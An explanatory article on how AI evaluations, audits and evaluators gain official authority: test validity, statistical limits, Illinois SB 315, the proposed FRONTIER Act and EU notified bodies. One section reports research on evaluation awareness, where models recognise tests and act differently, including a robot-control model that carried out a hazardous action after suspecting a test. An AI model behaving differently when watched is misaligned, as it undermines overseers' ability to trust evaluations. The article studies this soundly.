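# Official endorsement and authority of AI evaluation reports and evaluators

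## What an AI evaluation can show and how it gains authority

An AI evaluation is a test or structured study of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Companies that build AI systems run evaluations before they release a product, and they increasingly let outsiders run some too. Hospitals choosing software, regulators checking companies against the law, insurers setting premiums and judges hearing lawsuits then rely on the results. Most of them cannot repeat the tests or judge the methods, so they need some sign that the evaluator is competent and the report is sound. Governments have begun to provide this through official lists of auditors, approvals of systems, and laws that give a report legal consequences. How much authority evaluators should have depends largely on how much their tests can show.

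### Evaluations, audits and the people who use them

Researchers usually evaluate an AI system by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. Some tests measure capability, such as skill at hacking or biology. Others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

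An AI audit checks a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, which may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own safety framework. Auditors can use test results as evidence, but they may also read internal records and interview staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors of the leading developers look at the whole company, because harm can come from weak security or poor internal decisions as well as from the model (the trained program at the core of an AI system). For example, a model that does well on every test may still be poorly protected against theft.

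Certification is an evaluator's statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is an authorised body's finding that an evaluator is competent to do a defined scope of work. For example, an accredited laboratory might certify a chatbot.

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Outside evaluators include consultancies, academics, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and nonprofits such as METR, which tests frontier models, and SecureBio, which tests the models' knowledge of biology. Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that promotes laws on independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

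An outsider may take part in testing without checking the developer's safety claims. Developers also bring in third parties for specialist knowledge or extra staff during busy periods of testing, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body. The outsider may also have too little time. SecureBio disclosed that it received four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, instead of the agreed five. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

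People use evaluation results for different purposes. Buyers want to avoid repeating the same checks on every product. Some insurers exclude AI harms from their policies altogether because they have so little data on the risk. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply some of that data. They also expect a company that followed a credible audit to find it easier to show a court that it took reasonable care, which could affect who pays for an injury.

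### Four forms of authority

Officials can give weight to an evaluation in four ways:

- They can give the evaluator a credential, such as registration, a licence, designation or accreditation. Registration may involve no test of competence at all.
- They can approve a particular report, or the system that the report describes.
- They can attach a legal effect to the report. A law might forbid sale without one. It might make a favourable report an affirmative defence, a fact that defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. Or it might create a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the court must draw unless the other side brings enough evidence against it.
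- A judge can admit the evaluator's findings as expert evidence. Admission only lets the court consider them. How much they count is a separate question of weight.

A public authority can grant any one of these without granting the others. California passed laws in 2026 to set up a registry of AI auditors, but being listed does not by itself determine how a court treats an auditor's report. A city can require an audit of hiring software without licensing anyone to perform it. A government institute can publish test results that are not binding. A judge can hear an academic without a credential, and can exclude an accredited laboratory's report because the tests do not address the question in the case.

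Each form of endorsement covers something different. An evaluator receives a credential before writing the report, so the credential cannot show that the report is right. Approval of a system does concern the result, but it may cover only the version that the evaluator tested. Readers can easily mistake "a state-registered auditor found this product safe" for "the state found this product safe", and a developer's marketing department has an incentive not to correct them.

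### Why a result supports only a narrow conclusion

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A benchmark labelled "reasoning", for example, has it only if a high score is good evidence of reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as is typical for a concept like "harmlessness". Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Small design choices can also weaken validity. For example, an exam written for students without calculators contains numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it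 does not predict how the model handles harder numbers.

A model with good scores can also cause harms in use that the evaluation missed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models.

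A stronger test might also draw out more of a model's abilities. Evaluators call this elicitation, and it costs money. AI agents work through long tasks step by step, and evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (word fragments) an agent may process. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised those caps for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that scores in several fields kept climbing. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this line of work, gives an example from the institute's hacking tests. AISI estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens moved that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

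More computing power did not help on every test. On a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual computing budget. But where a score is still rising when the test stops, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. This is a particular problem for safety reports, because their reassuring finding is often that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, and a test with more computing power can overturn it.

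Evaluation findings can go out of date because developers constantly adjust models and the software around them, and users find new uses for them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them fail. This requires a record of what the evaluator tested and when, which academic work often lacks. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited papers that evaluate language models and found that only 18.4% of those available in full stated the date of the evaluation. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the specific models tested.

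One problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could, when asked, tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, and the newest model in each developer's family scored highest. These results do not show that models consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or that they act differently when they suspect a test.

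The evidence on that second point is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of bias in models' answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, and measured bias fell for almost all the models. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, one open-weight model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the study found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode the model suspected a test and noted that refusing might be the "correct" answer, but still poured the hazardous liquid. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work, including one study that found little effect on behaviour in open-weight reasoning models and another that found awareness raised one model's refusal rate.

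The effect of evaluation awareness seems to depend on the model and the test, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction for it. An evaluator who sees good behaviour has to find out whether awareness affected that result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment for this reason.

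### What 300 clean tests establish

Even when a test is valid and the system neither changes nor detects that it is being tested, passing every test only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a system passes all of 300 independent tests. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 4.9% for *p* = 1%. Any failure rate above 1% would therefore produce this result less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. In general, the bound after *n* tests with no failures is about 3/*n*.

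If the system handles 100,000 conversations a day, a 1% failure rate means 1,000 failures daily. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't rule out a number as high as about 1,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how many clean tests an evaluator needs to hold the chance of wrongly passing a system below 5%. Set beside the daily failures in this example, the figures look like this:

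| Failure rate to exclude | Clean tests needed | Failures a day in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 1 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so a run with no failures on any of them falls short of the second row. That may be acceptable when the failure in question is a rude answer, but it plainly isn't when the failure is help with a weapon.

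These figures assume independent tests, but test writers often produce many variants of one template. If 300 prompts come in groups of ten whose results are mildly correlated (0.1), a standard correction treats them as equivalent to about 158 independent prompts. The bound then rises to roughly 1.9%, or 1,900 failures a day.

The tests must also resemble real use, which is harder to achieve. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the tests' designers meant to imitate attackers, and no large public collection of real attacks exists to compare them with. Even so, a system that fails only on requests unlike any in the test could pass all 300 and still fail in most of its conversations.

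Kaur argues against people who conclude that safety tests are worthless. Three hundred clean results are good evidence against *common* failures and are inexpensive to obtain. But readers can judge this evidence only if the report gives the number of tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a bare "0%", with no denominator or rounding rule, does not even establish that there were no failures.

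### Whether official endorsement helps or harms

Critics of official endorsement worry most about false assurance, meaning confidence that goes beyond what the evaluation supports. A careful evaluator can report that it ran 300 tests on one version of a model during four days of access, but an official seal shows only that the model was approved. If the law also gives the developer a defence, the developer keeps that defence even when the harm came from something the evaluator never examined. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

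They also worry that the state will lock in immature methods. Bengio and colleagues describe the general dilemma that waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed, but acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. AISI's hacking tests show how quickly this could happen. When the institute raised its token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated rate of progress over the past year rose by about 60%. If a regulator had written the smaller cap into an official test method, evaluators who followed it exactly would have kept underestimating the models. Developers would also have had good reason to train for the official test.

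Defenders of credentials reply that evaluation without them is already working badly. At a workshop reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticised a practice in which companies write their own tests and "grade themselves". Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the same workshop that there was no clear framework for judging which outside evaluators were trustworthy, and in what areas. A buyer comparing two professional-looking reports has no good way to tell whether either evaluator is competent. Careful developers suffer too, because less careful rivals can make the same safety claims at lower cost.

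Bringing in outsiders does not solve this if the developer picks them and sets the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with them because they give it access to unreleased models and free computing. A credential could come with conditions that a lone evaluator cannot demand, such as disclosure of financial ties or a waiting period before staff move between auditor and developer. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar accreditation programme, plus an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a credential, modelled on the American board that oversees company accountants. On this view, accreditation should start soon because the methods are immature and someone has to be able to reject bad ones.

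Hardly anyone on either side of the debate over official endorsement claims that current tests can prove a system safe. The two sides are also often talking about different forms of authority. The case for endorsement is strongest for credentials, which concern an evaluator's skill and independence, and weakest for approvals and legal defences, which grant broad permission based on a narrow finding. A legislature could accredit evaluators without giving their reports special legal effect. Critics would still object that buyers and jurors may give extra weight to whatever an accredited evaluator signs, including conclusions that the tests don't support.

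## Required audits in Illinois and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act

Illinois is the first US state to make the largest AI developers hire outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. California and New York already required such companies to publish safety plans, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar apart from the Illinois audit. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by having the federal government license private organisations to judge whether the largest developers' safety plans are good enough.

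### What an Illinois auditor must find

The audit requirement applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each of these companies must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. A model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

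From January 1, 2028, each company must hire an auditor every year. A company that first meets the criteria after that date has 90 days to comply.

Under the act's independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one the following year. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor's consulting fees from the developer would count. It also sets no waiting period before an auditor's staff can go to work for the developer.

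An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that brings in a few specialists could probably meet this test. No state office checks whether auditors meet it, because Illinois neither licenses nor lists them. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although the standards specific to this field are new and voluntary.

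The auditor must state in the report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor must also explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to enforce it. The report must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

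The act does not require a list of what the auditor could not examine. This gap matters because the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on its premises. The auditor is entitled to all the material reasonably necessary for the job, but a reader has no sure way to tell how much of it the auditor was able to examine.

The developer must post a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. It may black out trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions. Officials who ask to see the report also get a redacted version, so they may struggle to check whether a redaction hides an embarrassing finding.

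A favourable report gives the developer no legal protection. The act leaves all other legal duties and remedies in place and gives auditors no immunity. An unfavourable report could have more effect, because it would give the attorney general, who alone can sue under the act, a signed account of the developer's deviations from its own framework. A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

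### Following a framework and having a good one

The Illinois audit produces a compliance finding, which states whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require. This differs from an adequacy finding, which is a judgement that the framework, if followed, would keep the risk acceptably low. The Illinois auditor checks that the framework covers ten required topics, including how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous. But the company sets its own thresholds, and the auditor does not have to say whether they are sensible.

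A framework might commit a developer to testing every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to adding a filter if the model scores above 60%. A competent compliance auditor with access to the records can check that the test took place before release, look up the score, and confirm that engineers installed the filter if one was required.

An adequacy verifier has to answer much harder questions, such as whether the test measures help a real attacker could use, whether the model would have scored higher with more compute, why the threshold is 60% rather than 40%, and how often determined users get past the filter. Answering them takes knowledge of biology, AI evaluation and how people attack models. Even a verifier with all three is limited by current tests. For example, ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes roughly 300,000 trials without a failure.

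Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the two jobs to grading an essay. A professor can quickly see that a student has answered the question, but judging whether the argument is sound takes work. If anything, the analogy understates the difficulty, because the professor has read many good and bad essays, while nobody has a long record of which frameworks prevented catastrophes and which did not.

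A company can also get a good compliance finding by promising very little, since vague commitments are easy to keep. Illinois limits this somewhat by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when a company weakens its promises. But most people will still take "passed its annual safety audit" as a statement about safety rather than about whether the company kept its commitments.

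### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would require both findings, from two kinds of evaluator. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and it went to two House committees the same day. It was still before them in September, according to LegiScan's tracking page *US HB9925* (2026).

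Like the Illinois law, the bill applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It then sorts them by size:

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
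| Who does it | A competent third party, unlicensed | A competent third party, unlicensed | A federally licensed verifier |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Main finding | Whether the developer followed the state's rules and its own framework | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether the developer's safeguards are adequate |
| Evaluator's immunity | None | None | Broad |

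The biggest developers would need both the compliance audit and the adequacy assessment. King supports the bill but points out two gaps. A research company could spend far more than $10 billion and stay out of the top tier because it has no revenue yet. Officials could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that trained a leading model more efficiently might not be covered at all.

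A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). An applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests and methods, how it would get developers to fix problems, how it would keep up with the technology, and the qualifications of its staff. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

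The bill defines that phrase as mitigation good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The verifier applies this test to the developer's framework, management, risk monitoring and safeguards, including those for models the developer uses only internally.

The result depends heavily on the numbers the verifier assumes. A 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage is an expected loss of $10 million, which looks small beside the benefits of a product that earns billions. A 1% chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million people is 10,000 expected deaths, which few verifiers would accept. But nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance of an event that has never happened, so two competent verifiers could study the same company and reach opposite conclusions.

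The bill is stricter than Illinois about what an adequacy report must disclose. The verifier must describe its scope and methods, any limits on its access, and every weakness it found, and must recommend fixes. It sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. If the verifier later decides that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days, which partly addresses the problem of findings going out of date as models change.

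The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General can demand the full report, and state attorneys general can sign up to receive reports. Members of the public cannot use freedom of information law to get the full report from the government.

A favourable adequacy report creates no presumption or defence for the developer. Developers don't need one to release a model, and an unfavourable report doesn't block a release. The bill penalises developers that deny access or fail to respond to a report. It has no specific penalty for failing to make the recommended fixes, though regulations might require some of them. The government's main power is an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce suspending or restricting a model, which can be issued only if there is an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that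 finds such a risk must report it within 72 hours. Fathom, Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

The bill might also end the Illinois audit requirement. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including outside audits for catastrophic risk. King reads this as covering new state laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists Illinois SB 315 among the statutes the clause targets. Illinois has partly planned for a federal law. Developers may comply with the state act by meeting federal rules, including on audits, that the state has designated as equivalent.

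### Immunity for verifiers

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), which the same two sponsors released on June 4 to collect comments. In that draft, a single licensed verifier made both the compliance and adequacy findings. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states opposed its broader limits on state law, and the sponsors narrowed them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) had called the draft "net-negative as written" but described the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

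The draft also gave verifiers immunity from claims over losses from a model they had audited, as Trahan's office explained in its *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The office's summary of the FRONTIER Act does not mention immunity, but section 5(q) of the introduced bill keeps the draft's provision almost word for word. The main change is that the sponsors dropped a rule requiring plaintiffs to set out every element of their claim in detail at the start.

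Section 5(q) bars lawsuits against a licensed verifier over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. The bill takes that term from a federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The plaintiff must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A verifier that acted consistently with the bill and its regulations has not committed wilful misconduct as a matter of law. The plaintiff cannot demand the verifier's internal documents until the verifier has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

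The argument for immunity is that nobody would take the work without it. The catastrophes in question cause at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties, and many of today's evaluators are small nonprofits that one lawsuit over such a catastrophe would bankrupt. They might not be able to get insurance, since some insurers refuse to cover AI harms. Evaluators that did take the work might turn away the riskiest developers or hedge their reports until they were useless. A jury that has just heard about a disaster may also find it hard to believe that a careful verifier could have judged the risk acceptable. Victims could still sue the developer, which has far more money.

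Opponents object that verifiers would have authority without responsibility. The government would rely on a verifier's judgement, and insurers and the public probably would too, but a verifier that carelessly skipped half its tests would owe the victims nothing. Developers would also choose and pay their own verifiers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives verifiers a financial incentive that may conflict with high safety standards. It proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead, so that the insurers assessing the risk would lose money if they got it wrong. That would improve the incentives, but only if insurers agree to cover these risks.

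The case for some protection seems strong, but it doesn't justify protection this broad. Congress could cap damages, or protect only verifiers that acted with reasonable care. The treatment of property damage is especially hard to defend. If a verifier deliberately hid a flaw and the model then destroyed $5 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue the verifier. The high standard of proof already gives honest verifiers much of the protection they may need from false accusations of fraud.

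Auditors in Illinois will start work in 2028 without immunity. If several capable firms compete for the contracts, that will be some evidence against the claim that nobody would do the work without immunity. It would not disprove the claim for every kind of audit, because an auditor who only certifies compliance is less exposed to liability than one who declares a catastrophic risk acceptable.

### Who checks the verifiers

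With lawsuits mostly ruled out, the main way to discipline a bad verifier would be to revoke its licence. The Under Secretary would have to do this after finding that the verifier's plan was misleading, that it had seriously departed from the plan or lost its independence, or that its methods were obsolete. The verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified lacked acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer had failed to act. The sponsors added this exception after the June draft. It is a good change because it gives verifiers a reason to report bad news.

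Supporters think competition between licensed verifiers would produce better oversight than fixed rules. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed such "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023, in which the government sets the goal and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of meeting it. King argues that this avoids writing today's technical standards into law and would attract engineers, insurance veterans and staff from government AI institutes. Verifiers would build track records, and developers would avoid those known for being slow or incompetent. Freedman says the market would consist of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

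But a developer looking for a fast, cheap verifier may also prefer a lenient one. King relies on the threat of revocation to prevent this, and the accountability Freedman describes depends on the same threat. The threat may work poorly because catastrophes are rare. A lenient verifier could operate for years before anything exposed its mistakes, and until then its record would look as clean as a strict rival's. The most promising safeguard in the bill seems to be the Under Secretary's power to order repeat assessments to check a verifier's findings. Using that power well would require expert staff who could decide when to order an assessment and interpret the results.

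Critics doubt that the licensing office would have such staff. The June draft gave the licensing job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing federal body that tests models. It authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the centre pay technical experts more than normal government salaries and charge verifiers fees. The FRONTIER Act creates the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions and provides no budget, hiring powers or licence fees. The new office would have 180 days to write the rules for frameworks and verifiers.

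The office would also have to decide whether each applicant's methods are good enough to ensure acceptable safety, which is a more general form of the adequacy question. If it can't, it will have to trust applicants' claims of competence, and the licence will mean little. The bill does allow panels of outside experts to advise on licences, and Congress could fund the office separately. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that it can supply testing methods to others.

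A shortage of verifiers would make revocation harder still. If only two organisations held licences, revoking one would leave the biggest developers with a single choice. The bill seems to allow for a slow start, since the duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the first one with spare capacity is licensed. Congress's auditors would report every year on the number of verifiers and their independence from the industry.

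In *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science*, the Virginia General Assembly told a state commission to assess whether a system of independent verifiers is feasible. The commission must consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, how well current methods test safeguards, what other states are doing and what a system would cost. It considers licensing, and whether the state's information technology agency or another agency could run the scheme, only if it recommends going ahead. Its deadline for reporting to the legislature was November 1, 2026. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme this spring, according to LawAI, in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court but not fully shield it.

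## The European Union's notified bodies and external model evaluators

Under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, a developer can release a model despite a bad report. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, forbids companies to sell certain AI systems without a certificate from an outside assessor. These assessors are called notified bodies because an EU country approves them and then notifies the European Commission, the EU's executive. Most are private companies, and many have spent decades certifying products such as lifts and medical devices.

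The certificate rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring tools, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that existing safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. Systems already on the market by the applicable date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

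### Which systems need an outside assessor

The Act's detailed requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems, and many of these never go to a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* page and the Omnibus set out these routes:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The developer alone |
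| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose developer fully applied the official standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body |

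Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it follows official standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also follows standards that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems.

A company whose software rejects thousands of job applicants can assess that software itself. The Commission may extend outside assessment to such uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of assessors could keep outside assessment limited to a few uses for years.

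The Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for any required outside assessment of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and of some systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, but the developer still pays that body directly.

### The presumption of conformity and the CE mark

European standards organisations write the official standards, called harmonised standards, at the Commission's request, and the EU lists them in its Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a system meeting a standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. This presumption of conformity spares a developer from arguing about what the Act's broad language on accuracy or robustness means, and a regulator who disagrees must show that the system doesn't comply. The presumption mainly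 affects access to the market, whereas a rebuttable presumption in a liability law would affect lawsuits.

A developer gets the presumption by following the standard, even if no outsider examines the system. The maker of a hiring tool could apply the standards, assess the tool itself and add the CE mark, which declares that a product complies with EU law. If a notified body carried out the assessment, its identification number must follow the mark, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. An informed buyer can therefore infer from a missing number that no notified body was responsible, but few buyers are likely to know this.

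The presumption is only as reliable as the standard behind it. If a standard had required hacking tests to use AISI's old token cap, a regulator would now have to overcome a presumption based on an obsolete test.

### Who may issue certificates

Notified bodies face much stricter independence rules than Illinois auditors do. The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its senior managers and assessors may help design or market high-risk AI or do other conflicting work, which explicitly includes consultancy. The body must also have permanent staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, and enough expertise to judge any work it subcontracts.

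A notified body must carry liability insurance unless its member state accepts liability or does the assessment itself. The EU thus assumes that someone could successfully sue an assessor, whereas the FRONTIER Act would shield its verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe.

Each country's notifying authority approves the bodies established there and may leave the checks to a national accreditation body. The Commission and the other countries then have two weeks to object if the applicant holds an accreditation certificate, or two months if it does not.

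Approval covers only particular kinds of system. The Omnibus created separate codes for AI that processes structured data, sound, text or images, for generative AI, and for emerging technologies such as AI agents. A body with approval for image-reading medical software could not use it to certify a device built on a chatbot. This restriction is sensible because competence in one kind of testing is weak evidence of competence in another.

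The Omnibus also lets bodies that already certify products under other EU laws assess the AI in those products, if the authorities have checked their independence and AI expertise. These bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act by January 28, 2028, about six months before the product rules take effect. This arrangement might prevent a shortage of assessors, but it relies heavily on checks that authorities made under older laws.

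### What a certificate covers and how it ends

The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes two examinations. In the first, the notified body reviews the developer's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring AI. In the second, it reviews the technical documentation for a particular system. It can get full access to the training and test data where relevant, and can demand more evidence or further tests. If the developer's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run adequate tests itself. It may examine the trained model's parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means.

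The certificate must identify the system, state the conclusions and give any conditions on its validity. It must also contain the information needed to evaluate the system's conformity. But Annex VII does not explicitly require the body to list what it did not test or could not see, which is the same gap as in Illinois.

According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate can last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for the listed uses, and the notified body can renew it after a reassessment. Audit findings about AI can go out of date within weeks, so the Act also requires developers to report any change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or start a new assessment. A substantial modification always requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning in use, changes that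 the developer planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial modifications.

This works only if developers can tell which changes matter. A developer could train its model to sound warmer, miss the extra errors this caused because benchmark scores barely moved, and conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report.

If a notified body finds that a system no longer complies, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline. The developer can appeal. If the notified body itself is failing, the national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its approval, and the Commission can do so if the country won't act.

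When a notified body loses its approval, the authority must require it to cancel or suspend any certificates it should not have issued. Its other certificates can stay valid for nine months if the authorities confirm that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. If another body is available, this makes it easier to remove a bad assessor without forcing all of its customers' systems off the market.

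### The PIP breast implants

The EU used notified bodies for medical devices long before it used them for AI, and the best-known failure involved breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German testing firm TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had made implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. PIP became insolvent, so women with the implants sought compensation from its certifier, TÜV Rheinland.

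A quality audit can miss this kind of fraud because it mainly checks procedures. An auditor might confirm that a company has a rule to buy only approved silicone, a log for every batch and a manager who signs the log. These checks don't reveal what is inside an implant if the company keeps false records or hides materials before an announced visit.

The public took the certificate to cover the implants themselves. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) described them as "certified as safe" by TÜV. The mistake is easy to make, since the implants carried a CE mark and the law required a certifier's involvement. Patients also have no reason to care about a manufacturer's procedures except as evidence about the product.

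Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that its auditors would have discovered that the implants contained the wrong silicone if they had inspected delivery notes and invoices, according to Brick Court Chambers, a set of London barristers. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law on medical devices required of a notified body.

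The Court ruled on February 16, 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take steps to ensure that the manufacturer obeyed the law (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*).

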